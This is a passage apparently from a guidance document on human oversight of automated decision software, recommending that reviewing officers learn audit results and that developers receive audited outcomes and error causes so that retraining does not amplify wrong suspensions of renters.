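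Officers should learn the results of the audits and planted files, including which errors they missed and which correct suspensions they overturned. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a theoretical paper on how people learn to judge AI output, suggests that beginners may gain little from seeing errors unless somebody explains them. An officer who missed the old register entry should therefore see the letter that contradicted it, as well as a score. Hearing about both kinds of mistake is more likely to help than a general reminder about stereotypes, since there was only weak evidence that an implicit association test improved decisions.

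Developers should receive the audited outcomes and the cause of each error, not just the list of overrides. Software retrained on the overrides alone would treat the officers' decisions as correct. In the example with renters and homeowners, it would count most of the wrong suspensions of renters as correct and propose more of them.
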